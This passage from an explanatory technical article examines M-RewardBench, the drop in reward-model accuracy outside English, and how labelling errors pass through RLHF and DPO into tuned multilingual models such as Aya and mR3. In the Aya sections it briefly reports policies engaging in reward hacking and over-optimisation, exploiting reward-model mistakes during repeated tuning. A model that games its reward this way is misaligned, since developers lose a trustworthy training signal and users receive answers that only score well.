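# What M-RewardBench implies for preference tuning and alignment outside English

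## What M-RewardBench measured and how reward errors reach a trained model

M-RewardBench is a test of reward models in 23 languages other than English. A reward model scores another language model's answers, or picks the better of two, in place of a human judge. Developers use these judgements in preference tuning, a late stage of training in which a language model that already follows instructions learns which answers people prefer. Most reward models learn from English data, and for years researchers tested them almost only in English. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated a popular English test and reported full results for 23 models, all of which did worse than they had in English. The Association for Computational Linguistics published the conference version of the paper in July 2025.

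A reward model's mistakes matter only if they end up in the model that people chat with. Whether they do depends on where in training the reward model is used.

### From preference pairs to a tuned model

The raw material of preference tuning is the preference pair: a prompt with two answers, one marked as chosen (better) and one as rejected (worse). A person can do the marking, and so can a model. To turn the marks into something a computer can optimise, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

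$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%.

RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses the formula in two stages. Developers first train a reward model on preference pairs, adjusting it so that chosen answers outscore rejected ones. Then the policy, which is the language model being tuned, writes its own answers to a set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm, often PPO (proximal policy optimization), shifts the policy toward answers that score well. The quantity to maximise is

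$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before tuning. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily. No human looks at the answers in this second stage. If the reward model ranks Persian answers badly, the bad ranking *is* the training signal for Persian.

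DPO, or direct preference optimization, takes a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving that for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one:

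$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)\right]$$

Minimising the DPO loss makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable than they are under the reference model. DPO needs no separate reward model when humans have labelled the pairs.

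In practice, a reward model is often still used at an earlier stage, because something has to label the preference pairs. According to Gureja and colleagues, multilingual projects typically use a trained reward model for RLHF or prompt a language model to choose the preferred answers for DPO. They describe the Okapi project of 2023, which combined elements of both. Its developers translated instructions, generated answers, translated the answers back into English, had ChatGPT rank them, trained a reward model on the rankings and then ran RLHF. An error in ChatGPT's ranking could pass into the reward model and then into the model that people used. Some developers now check their judges first. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual DPO, includes M-RewardBench scores for the reward model and the two language-model judges it relied on.

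### How the benchmark works

The English original, RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), consists of 2,985 preference pairs in which one answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other answer's code. The pairs fall into four categories. Chat pairs good answers to everyday requests with clearly weaker ones. Chat-Hard contains trick questions and pairs whose rejected answer looks polished but responds to a slightly different prompt. In Safety, the better answer is a refusal when the request is dangerous, and an ordinary answer when a harmless request merely contains an alarming word. Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

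Gureja and colleagues ran these pairs through Google Translate, had people check the output, and removed items that were badly translated or that make sense only in English. One discarded prompt asked for two rhymes for "moon", and another asked for corrections to the grammar of an English sentence, where the issue was a comma. They also dropped some coding tasks that machine translation handles poorly, such as ones about Excel functions. This left 2,869 items per language. Nearly all of the 116 removed items came from Chat (62) and Chat-Hard (49), so the translated chat categories are a somewhat different test from the English ones. The count of 23 languages includes Chinese twice, once for each script.

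M-RewardBench also includes a translation category, which RewardBench lacks. Reward models judge translations between English and German and between English and Chinese, with human ratings determining the correct answers. Each pair in the easy half contains the best- and worst-rated of five translations, while each pair in the hard half contains two from the middle. GPT-4o, the top scorer, got between 87% and 98% on the easy sets, depending on translation direction, and between 61% and 80% on the hard ones.

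The metric throughout is accuracy: the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. A coin flip gets 50%. How a model expresses its ranking depends on its type:

- A classifier reward model has training that makes it output a number for each answer, and the higher number wins.
- A generative reward model is a language model with a prompt telling it to act as judge. It reads both answers and names a winner.
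- An implicit reward model is a model that has been through DPO. Its score for an answer is the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$ from the derivation above, so a chat model can serve as a judge without further training.

"Correct" here means matching the label on the English original. Gureja and colleagues had native speakers of three languages check a sample of those labels, but the benchmark is not designed to test preferences that vary by place.

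### The size of the gap

Generative reward models scored about 3% lower on average in the other languages than in English, and the largest drop was 6%. Classifier and implicit models scored more than 8% lower on average, with a maximum drop above 13%. Models that did well in English mostly did well elsewhere too (the two sets of scores correlate at 0.92), so the English test is a decent way to tell which model is better, but it doesn't reliably predict how good that model will be in a language such as Hindi.

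Some models varied much more across languages than their averages show. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the study, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language, while Tülu 2.5 13B RM, a classifier from the Allen Institute for AI, ranged from 75.2% in Portuguese down to 56.3% in Hindi. Classifiers did not always score below generative judges. URM Llama 3.1 8B, also a classifier, averaged 76.2%, ahead of a generative judge almost nine times its size, though its score fell to 64.0% in Hebrew.

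For the ten leading models Gureja and colleagues broke the losses down by category. Averaging their figures separately for the seven generative models and the three others brings out a pattern that the overall averages blur:

| Category | Items per language | Average drop, all ten (points) | Seven generative | Three others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 296 | 6.22 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Chat-Hard | 407 | 5.60 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
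| Safety | 736 | 5.96 | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning | 1,430 | 2.26 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

(The prose of the paper attaches the 5.96 to Chat-Hard. The table in the paper has it under Safety, and the individual scores bear the table out.)

Ordinary chat is thus barely a problem for the generative judges but a severe one for the other models. Some of those other models had little room to fall on Chat-Hard, which may be why it looks like an exception. Tülu 2 13B DPO, for example, scored only 58.3% on it in English, not far above chance, according to Lambert and colleagues. A plausible reason for the small drop in Reasoning is that about two thirds of its items compare working code with buggy code, and code looks much the same whatever language the question is in. Safety scores fell for nine of the ten models, though how that affects a tuned model's behaviour is a separate question.

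Gureja and colleagues report that reward models did best in Portuguese, averaging 68.7%, and worst in Arabic, averaging 62.8%. In their full results table, the average over all 23 models is still highest for Portuguese, at 70.5%, but lowest for Persian, at 64.1%, with Arabic at about 66%. The gap between the best and worst languages is around six points in both cases. They also found that reward models tend to do better in languages with more data available. Data availability can't fully explain the differences, since Persian and Hindi are in a higher resource class than Indonesian but score lower. Script may also matter, as models did best on text in Latin and Cyrillic letters.

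Some of the gap may come from the translations rather than the reward models. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate than with NLLB 3.3B, a weaker open translation model. M-RewardBench did not test human translations, which might raise scores further. Translation errors hardly matter for a classifier that loses 13 points, but they could account for a good part of the generative judges' apparent weakness in a language, since their average loss is only about 3 points.

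Accuracy also doesn't show which items a model gets wrong. A model that is right 75% of the time in both English and Indonesian might make the same mistakes in both, or it might choose differently on as many as half the items. M-RewardBench therefore also compared each model's choices in each language with its choices in English, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level). No model reached 1, and the ranking by kappa differed from the ranking by accuracy. For example, Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but less consistent with its English choices. Most of the disagreements were in Chat, where fewer items have an objective right answer.

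These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and the best judges have since nearly closed the gap on this test. *mR3* (2025) lists a multilingual Nemotron judge with 49 billion parameters at 89.0% on M-RewardBench, compared with 89.6% on RewardBench.

### An illustration: mislabelled pairs in German and Persian

Gureja and colleagues tested reward models but tuned nothing with them, so they did not measure how much harm a weak reward model could do. A rough calculation can give some idea. Tülu 2 13B DPO, an implicit reward model, averages 76.4% over the four categories in English, 73.6% in German and 57.5% in Persian. Suppose a developer uses it to label DPO pairs in German and Persian, and its errors are random, so that each label is right with probability $p$ regardless of the pair.

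For a single pair, one step of DPO moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c|x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r|x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. Rafailov and colleagues designed the $\sigma$ factor to give more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. At the very first step, however, the policy and the reference model are identical. All the implicit rewards are zero, and every pair gets the same weight, one half. A correct label then pushes the policy toward the better answer, and a wrong label pushes it exactly as hard toward the worse one. The expected step is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ times the step that perfect labels would have produced.

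The net signal per pair is 0.47 for German and 0.15 for Persian. Out of 1,000 Persian pairs, 575 move training in the right direction and 425 move it in the wrong one, which leaves a net 150. The same number of German pairs leaves a net 472. A Persian dataset therefore provides about a third as much signal as a German dataset of the same size.

The factor $2p-1$ also appears in theory covering the whole of training. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) analysed a corrected form of DPO for labels that flip at random with probability $\varepsilon = 1-p$. They proved that the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of pairs, and $1-2\varepsilon$ equals $2p-1$. To keep that bound fixed, $n$ has to grow with the square of $1/(2p-1)$, so Persian would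 need about ten times as many pairs as German. The proof assumes a simplified class of policies and a developer who knows the flip rate, so the factor of ten is very approximate.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested the effect of label errors on small models working in English in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's labels as correct, corrupted them at controlled rates, and ran DPO on a model of 770 million parameters. They then measured the win rate, here the share of prompts on which the tuned model's answer beat the untuned one's. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another ten points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, another ten points could lower it by 20 to 30. The German error rate in the illustration (26.4%) falls in the first range and the Persian one (42.5%)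 in the second. Tuning still helped with 45% of labels wrong but did harm at 50%, so even the Persian data would probably be better than nothing.

Assuming that errors are random is optimistic. Gao and colleagues found three kinds of error about equally damaging, but none was consistently biased in one direction. Suppose a judge with 57.5% accuracy is right on 90% of factual questions and 25% of requests for advice, with each category making up half the pairs. The factor $2p-1$ is then 0.8 for the factual questions and *minus* 0.5 for the advice. Training therefore makes the policy worse on advice, and more data of the same kind makes it do so more reliably. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a variant of DPO for this situation, which estimates a separate flip probability for each pair and can reverse the update where that probability exceeds one half.

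Model judges do seem to err in patterns. *DeDPO* (2026) found systematic differences between an AI labeller and human labellers on images, and plain DPO trained on the AI's labels beat several methods designed to withstand random flips. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives a similar warning about human raters, arguing that a reward model is likely to learn any error that consistently leans one way. Tülu 2 13B DPO scored 20 points lower outside English on Chat but one point higher on Reasoning, so a single error rate probably doesn't fit all pairs. The published averages don't show whether it scores below 50% on any particular kind of Persian prompt.

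### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts the tuned model

The illustration assumes that a reward model is as accurate on training data as on the benchmark, and that accuracy is what matters for the tuned model. Gureja and colleagues address the second assumption in the first limitation they list, saying they do not know whether a high score on M-RewardBench goes with good multilingual results after tuning.

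Even in English, a reward model's benchmark score only loosely predicts the quality of the policy trained with it. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same initial policy with several reward models. Two of these, both with 13 billion parameters, scored 61.0 and 79.8 on RewardBench, but the policy trained with the higher-scoring one did slightly worse over a broad set of tests, averaging 61.6 compared with 62.2.

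*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that how well benchmark accuracy predicts a policy's performance depends on how the reward model is used. In best-of-N sampling, where the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks one, accuracy on the English benchmark correlated at 0.87 with results across 113 reward models. In RLHF with 17 reward models, accuracy helped identify the bad ones, but all those with decent accuracy or better gave about the same result. A reward model built from a different base model than the policy could do badly despite a top score. If this pattern carries over to other languages, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 82% may not harm the policy at all, while a fall to near chance would harm it considerably. This is a guess, but a useful one when interpreting an average drop of 3%.

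*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) ran a direct test outside English, which Gureja and colleagues had left for future work. It used 17 reward models to tune an 8-billion-parameter policy on multilingual prompts. Accuracy on M-RewardBench explained less than a tenth of the variation in how well the tuned models did, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. The evidence is thin because the test covered only 17 reward models and one starting policy, and new benchmarks tend to look good in the papers that introduce them.

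## The case for collecting preference data in many languages

Reward models are less accurate in languages with little data, and preference tuning passes their errors on to the policy. A developer who wants a well-tuned Greek model should therefore get Greek preference pairs to train the reward model, the policy or both.

M-RewardBench supports only part of this case. Gureja and colleagues concluded that "high-quality, diverse data" matters for building multilingual reward models, because scores rose with the quality of the translations and with the amount of data a language has. But they varied the translation quality of the test, and they didn't retrain any reward models to see whether more data would close the gap. Their measure of data availability also covers more than preference pairs. Greek may be short of ordinary text, in which case collecting Greek preference pairs wouldn't address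 that shortage.

Three months earlier, in July 2024, Cohere For AI had made the much stronger claim that multilingual preference data is "necessary for aligning multilingual LLMs". Cohere For AI, now called Cohere Labs, is Cohere's research arm and develops the Aya family of open multilingual models.

### The Aya 23 experiments

The Okapi models, which were trained on translated preference data, did worse than later multilingual models that had no preference tuning. Either preference tuning works poorly with many languages at once, or the data was poor. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) suspected the data, because machine translation leaves a stilted style, known as translationese, that a policy can pick up when it trains on translated answers.

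They therefore built preference pairs in which translationese would usually lose. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations shared by users, and machine-translated them into 22 languages. Two Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command, which is mainly proficient in English, answered in English, and a translation system converted its answer into the target language. Command R+, which has stronger multilingual training, answered in the target language directly. A Cohere reward model ranked the two answers, and the translated one lost 91% of the time. Training on these pairs pushes the policy toward text written directly in the target language and away from text translated from English.

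No speaker of the 22 languages expressed a preference, so the data here was generated rather than collected. The reward model's contribution is also hard to determine, because always choosing the untranslated answer would have reproduced about 90% of the labels.

The policy was Aya 23 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model for 23 languages that had no preference tuning yet. Dang and colleagues tuned it with DPO on the stored pairs, and separately with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a simpler relative of PPO. Like PPO, RLOO is an online method, which works on fresh answers from the policy. In these runs the policy wrote two answers per prompt, and with two answers the update is proportional to

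$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1|x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2|x)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score minus the drift penalty. The square bracket has the same form as in DPO's update. But DPO keeps returning to a fixed stock of answers by other models, while RLOO compares the policy's own latest attempts, so the reward model has to rank text it has never seen, in every language of the prompts, until training ends.

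Each method ran on four mixtures of data. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the tuned model with the original on 200 everyday prompts in each of the 23 languages. It could declare a tie, so a win rate below 50% can still be an improvement if it exceeds the loss rate.

| Preference data | DPO, wins / losses (%) | RLOO, wins / losses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 |
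| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 |

The paper's main comparison is the rise from 46.4% to 53.4% under RLOO. Those two runs differ in both the amount of data and the number of languages, but the extra data didn't produce the gain, since 50,000 prompts in 23 languages did just as well. So did 50,000 prompts in five languages (English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese). Each figure is based on 4,600 comparisons, so sampling error alone is around 0.7 points, and the three multilingual RLOO runs are practically tied.

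Languages apparently gained as much from preference data in other languages as from their own. After RLOO on English alone, the other 22 languages improved a little, with 46.3% wins against 39.3% losses. After RLOO on five languages, the 18 languages with no preference data reached a win rate of 54.9%. The overall average implies a win rate of about 52.6% for the five that did have data.

It is therefore too strong to call multilingual preference data "necessary" if that means each language needs its own pairs. In the RLOO runs, training on English pairs alone missed much of the possible improvement, and adding four more languages recovered most of it. This may be because English pairs cannot teach a policy to avoid translationese, since the English answers aren't translations. Pairs in five languages may be enough to teach a policy to avoid it in general.

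Wider coverage did help in two places. On summarisation, going from five languages to 23 raised the RLOO win rate from 65.1% to 70.7%. And DPO, which many developers prefer because it is cheaper to run, barely transferred: with five languages in training, the 18 others won 43.3% and lost 39.5%. A developer committed to DPO has a better reason to cover every language, though spreading a fixed budget that thin may cost something in English, where the DPO win rate fell from 52.0% to 44.5%. (That figure rests on only 200 prompts.)

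### Did anyone check the reward model?

Gureja and colleagues listed this work among earlier multilingual tuning projects and criticized all of them for not investigating how well their reward models worked across languages. Sara Hooker is an author of both papers, so the criticism applies partly to her own work.

Dang and colleagues compared their reward model's choices with GPT-4 Turbo's on 512 pairs per language and found almost no gap between English and the average across 23 languages. The two models agreed 87.9% of the time in English and 87.3% on average. Among the languages with published figures, agreement was lowest in Turkish (84.4%) and highest in Portuguese (91.0%).

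The check was easy, however, because the pairs again compared Command with Command R+. Two judges that both tend to favour the stronger model will agree on most such pairs, even if they are poor at judging closer ones. GPT-4 Turbo also supplied the win rates, so high agreement shows that the training signal was consistent with the final evaluation, but not that either matches what Turkish speakers prefer. The Cohere reward model had scored 88.2 on the English RewardBench, fourth on the leaderboard at the time, but M-RewardBench does not cover it.

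In the RLOO run on the 230,000-prompt mixture, performance fell markedly after half a pass through the data, and the win rate in the table comes from the best checkpoint. Dang and colleagues suspected over-optimisation, in which a policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly. More prompts in more languages would give the policy more opportunities to do this, especially in languages where the reward model is weak. The team didn't test this explanation, but M-RewardBench's results would lead one to expect over-optimisation.

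### From Aya Expanse to Tiny Aya

M-RewardBench grew out of the Aya community. Cohere's *Expedition Aya* (2024) describes a six-week open challenge meant to connect researchers around the world and start new multilingual projects. The team that built the benchmark took part and won a silver award, and Hugging Face's *Expedition 24* page still hosts the data and lists Gureja as a member. A Cohere grant also helped pay to run Cohere's models on the benchmark. So the claim that multilingual preference data is necessary, the benchmark that seems to support it and the models built on it come from overlapping groups of people at a company that sells multilingual models. Their results may well be right, but they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent studies would be.

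Cohere's next models, Aya Expanse 8B and 32B, relied on reward models even more heavily. In *Aya Expanse*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) had a pool of teacher models answer each prompt and used an internal reward model to choose the best answer for ordinary instruction training. The best- and worst-scoring answers then became preference pairs for a round of DPO. Three online rounds followed, in which the policy wrote several answers per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and DPO ran on the resulting pairs. Further rounds added little and sometimes led to reward hacking, where the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes.

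The team measured progress with m-ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that it translated into 22 other languages with Google Translate. Against Google's Gemma 2 9B, the older Aya 23 8B had a win rate of 39.1%. New instruction training raised this to 48.2%, averaging the weights of several separately trained models added 5.1 points, and preference tuning added 7.1, bringing Aya Expanse to 60.4%. GPT-4o judged these comparisons. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge, Aya Expanse's win rate was 9.3 points higher, a larger change than preference tuning had produced. There was no version with English-only preference data, so the 7.1 points measure the effect of the whole tuning stage, not the effect of using many languages.

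Aya Expanse 32B, one of the judges tested in M-RewardBench, scored similarly across languages, from 67.9% in Korean to 73.9% in Ukrainian. Its scores fell by no more than 3.2 points from English in any category, and it came third in judging translations, just behind GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. But it averaged 71.9% overall, while Gemma 2 9B, which is less than a third of its size and not officially described as multilingual, averaged 76.6%. Extensive multilingual training may help a judge perform equally well across languages, but a generally more capable judge can still beat it in nearly every one.

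By 2026 Cohere Labs was using far less preference tuning in at least one release. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model on 70 languages. They gave only the general-purpose version a preference stage, which they call minimal. That stage teaches the model its name and supported languages, and maintains safe behaviour. They kept it small so that the model would not forget other skills and would be easier for users to adapt. Most of the multilingual effort went into instruction data. For a subset of that data, three large models answered each prompt, and a language model acting as judge combined the best parts of their answers into one. Aya Expanse instead used a reward model to pick the best answer.

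Tiny Aya performed unusually evenly across languages. On everyday prompts in 66 languages, it averaged 86.9 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 6.2 between languages, while Gemma 3 4B averaged 77.6 with a standard deviation of 24.9. On harder prompts, the newer Qwen3.5-4B averaged higher than Tiny Aya (76.7 against 67.4), but its scores varied more than twice as much between languages. A small model can evidently do well in many languages without a large multilingual preference dataset. Tiny Aya may still have benefited from one indirectly, because it learned by imitating the answers of teacher models that had been preference-tuned.

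Salamanca and colleagues also cite M-RewardBench as evidence that model judges are imperfectly aligned across languages, and they stopped using win rates during development. Early versions of Tiny Aya had beaten Gemma 3 4B more than 90% of the time in Welsh because they produced Welsh, whatever its quality. The team instead scored accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency from 1 to 7 each. These scores at least distinguish good Welsh from bad, but they still come from a language model that may have the same biases.

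### Judges that learn from many languages

The work above concerns the policy's training data. Other groups have worked on the judge, and their results bear more directly on the gap reported in M-RewardBench.

M-Prometheus, a multilingual version of the open judge Prometheus 2, was trained on 480,000 examples, many of them translated, in six languages. According to *mR3*, the 7-billion-parameter version scores 77.5% on M-RewardBench and 76.8% on the English test, so it no longer scores higher in English. Its English-trained predecessor of the same size scored 67.3% on M-RewardBench and 72.1% on the English test. Some of that improvement probably comes from a better base model. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 is a set of human preferences that includes a dozen or so languages. Nvidia used it to train English and multilingual versions of a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron judge.

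*mR3* is a family of judges for 72 languages. Its developers pooled over 3 million public examples, including human preferences, exam questions, mathematics, code and safety labels. A large open model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote out its reasoning and a verdict for each example three times: once with the instructions and reasoning in English, once with only the instructions in the example's own language, and once with both in that language. The developers kept the examples it got right all three times, discarded those that a smaller model could solve every time, and cut the rest to 100,000. They then trained Qwen3 models on these examples, from easiest to hardest.

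The scores below, as of January 2026, let readers compare English and multilingual training. R3, an earlier series of judges, was trained only on English.

| Judge | Languages of judge training | M-RewardBench (%) | English RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 84.51 | 88.04 |
| R3, 4B | English | 84.64 | 87.50 |
| mR3, 4B | 72 | 87.61 | 89.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | none | 88.46 | 89.72 |
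| R3, 14B | English | 88.07 | 91.00 |
| mR3, 14B | 72 | 89.18 | 90.79 |
| Nemotron 49B | English | 88.25 | 88.72 |
| Nemotron 49B | a dozen or so | 89.03 | 89.62 |

The case for multilingual data looks good for the 4B model. English training did not change its score outside English, while multilingual training raised it by three points. At 14B, English training widened the gap between English and other languages, adding 1.3 points in English and lowering the score elsewhere by 0.4. But outside English, the multilingual 14B judge is only 1.1 points ahead of the English-trained one and 0.7 ahead of plain Qwen3-14B, which had no training as a judge. The training sets also differ in size as well as language, since the multilingual mR3 models had 100,000 examples and these English-trained R3 models had between 4,000 and 14,000.

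Nemotron's multilingual data helped even less. It added 0.8 points on M-RewardBench and 0.9 on the English test, so the English advantage didn't shrink. The multilingual version had nearly twice as many examples, and more data of any kind might have produced the same gains.

GPT-4 Turbo led M-RewardBench in 2024 with 83.5%, and an open model with 4 billion parameters and no training as a judge now does better, though the test items have been public since October 2024 and newer models may have seen some of them. The 14B mR3 judge scores 1.6 points lower outside English than in English, and translation errors could explain a gap that small. These are all generative judges, however, and the table in *mR3* doesn't include classifiers, whose scores fell the most outside English in 2024.

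Multilingual training most improved judges' reasoning in the user's language, a benefit that accuracy doesn't capture. All the scores above come from judges that received English instructions and reasoned in English, which remained the most accurate arrangement even after training in 72 languages. In a study with 20 native speakers of 12 languages, raters gave the trained judges' reasoning in the user's language 2.78 out of 3 for factual correctness, compared with 2.06 for the untrained Qwen3-14B. That improvement would matter to a Thai developer who wants to check why a judge rejected an answer, even if the verdicts were no better.

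*mR3* also uses such judges to label data for DPO, with prompts from M-RewardBench itself, a multilingual instruction dataset and a mathematics benchmark. It tunes a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twice, once with labels from the 14B mR3 judge and once with labels from the multilingual Nemotron. The two judges' scores on M-RewardBench differ by only 0.15 points.

| Test of the tuned policy | Before DPO | Nemotron as judge | mR3 as judge |
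|---|---|---|---|
| m-ArenaHard v2.0, 23 languages (win rate, %) | 39.1 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| m-ArenaHard v2.0, English only (win rate, %) | 49.1 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
| INCLUDE, regional knowledge in 44 languages (%) | 65.0 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| Olympiad mathematics, 38 languages (%) | 40.2 | 42.4 | 44.0 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics, 55 languages (%) | 60.8 | 63.4 | 65.9 |

Both policies improved substantially. Nemotron's policy did better on open-ended requests across languages, by a margin larger than the statistical uncertainty, while mR3's did better on knowledge and mathematics. In English alone, their win rates are too close to separate. The differences may be because mR3 was trained partly on exam questions and mathematics problems, while Nemotron was trained on human preferences between answers. For anyone choosing between judges that score near 89%, the training data is probably a better guide than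 a fraction of a point on the benchmark.

Both judges in this experiment had multilingual training. The English-trained Nemotron scores within a point of them on M-RewardBench. Tuning the same policy with Nemotron would have directly tested whether the extra languages matter, but *mR3* does not report that run.

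## The case that English preference data transfers well enough

The opposing case rests on results like that of the English-trained Nemotron judge, which nearly matched its multilingual counterpart. A reward model begins as a language model already trained on text in dozens of languages. English preference pairs then teach it what makes one answer better than another, such as being correct or addressing the question. Little of that is specific to English. If the underlying model represents a Korean answer and its English translation in similar ways, the judgement should carry over. Imperfect transfer can be enough, because preference tuning only needs a judge that usually ranks two answers to the same prompt correctly. English pairs are also plentiful, so using them avoids the work of collecting or translating pairs in languages such as Greek.

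English preference pairs can train a reward model or train the policy directly. The case that they transfer well enough is stronger for the reward model. When Dang and colleagues tuned Aya 23 on English pairs alone, the model improved only a little in other languages.

### Judges that cross languages

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues made this argument in *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), six months before M-RewardBench appeared. They trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in six languages and of chatbot answers in three. They then used each reward model to align policies in the other languages, through reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling. For some of the language pairs, fluent speakers compared the aligned policies' outputs with those of the unaligned policies, and preferred the aligned outputs in up to about 70% of cases.

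A reward model trained on ratings in another language sometimes did better than one trained on ratings in the policy's own language. Wu and colleagues suspect that over-optimisation is the reason. A Spanish reward model may have learned to favour certain Spanish words, and a Spanish policy can learn to repeat them. An English reward model's preferences for certain English words would matter less, because a Spanish policy rarely writes in English. The direct evidence for this is thin, because word counts alone explained 65% of the variation in scores when reward models judged their own language and 63% when they judged another.

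Reward models trained on ratings in one language and used in another had an average win rate of 58.8%, slightly better than the 57.5% for those trained on machine-translated ratings. English was most often the best source language.

Many of these reward models scored poorly on accuracy, the usual measure. The Vietnamese one was about as accurate as always guessing the more common label, yet policies tuned with it improved. Across source languages, a reward model's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how well it worked for tuning (a rank correlation of 0.1). If that holds more widely, a gap of a few points on M-RewardBench is a weak reason to collect new data. However, all six languages have a fair amount of text available, and Wu and colleagues warn that the pattern could differ for languages with less.

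### English pairs against their translations

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They assembled 86,000 preference pairs from five English datasets and machine-translated them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They trained a separate reward model on each version, starting from each of two multilingual models with 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. An appendix adds a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Each cell below gives the accuracy of the reward model trained on pairs translated into the test language, then the accuracy of the one trained on the English originals.

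| Test language | Llama 3B (%) | Qwen 3B (%) | Qwen 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.0 / 79.3 | 75.5 / 78.1 | 81.0 / 80.1 |
| Italian | 73.0 / 79.0 | 75.8 / 79.0 | 79.1 / 80.0 |
| Korean | 67.3 / 71.6 | 68.5 / 72.8 | 72.7 / 73.3 |
| Chinese | 65.6 / 70.2 | 69.4 / 72.2 | 69.6 / 70.7 |

At 3B, the English-trained model scores higher in every language, by 2.6 to 6.0 points. At 7B, its advantage shrinks to about a point, and it scores lower in Spanish. The 7B model trained on Spanish translations averages 77.0% over the four test languages, a point above the English-trained one, so English is not the best training language at that size.

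The averages also obscure a large exception on ordinary Chinese chat, where the English-trained 3B models scored 14.0 points (Llama) and 11.1 points (Qwen) below the Chinese-trained ones. The Llama model's 54.7% is barely better than guessing. The English-trained models still had the higher Chinese average because they led by 26.7 and 16.9 points on Reasoning. Without Reasoning, the Chinese-trained models lead by 2.8 and 1.8 points. The chat deficit is still 12.9 points at 7B, so the headline result is a poor guide for someone building a Chinese chatbot.

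Hong and colleagues attribute the English advantage to how much training disturbs the base model. They fed each reward model the same passage in five languages, took the internal vector at the last layer for each, and stacked the five vectors into a matrix. Their measure is the matrix's largest singular value divided by the sum of all five:

$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_5}$$

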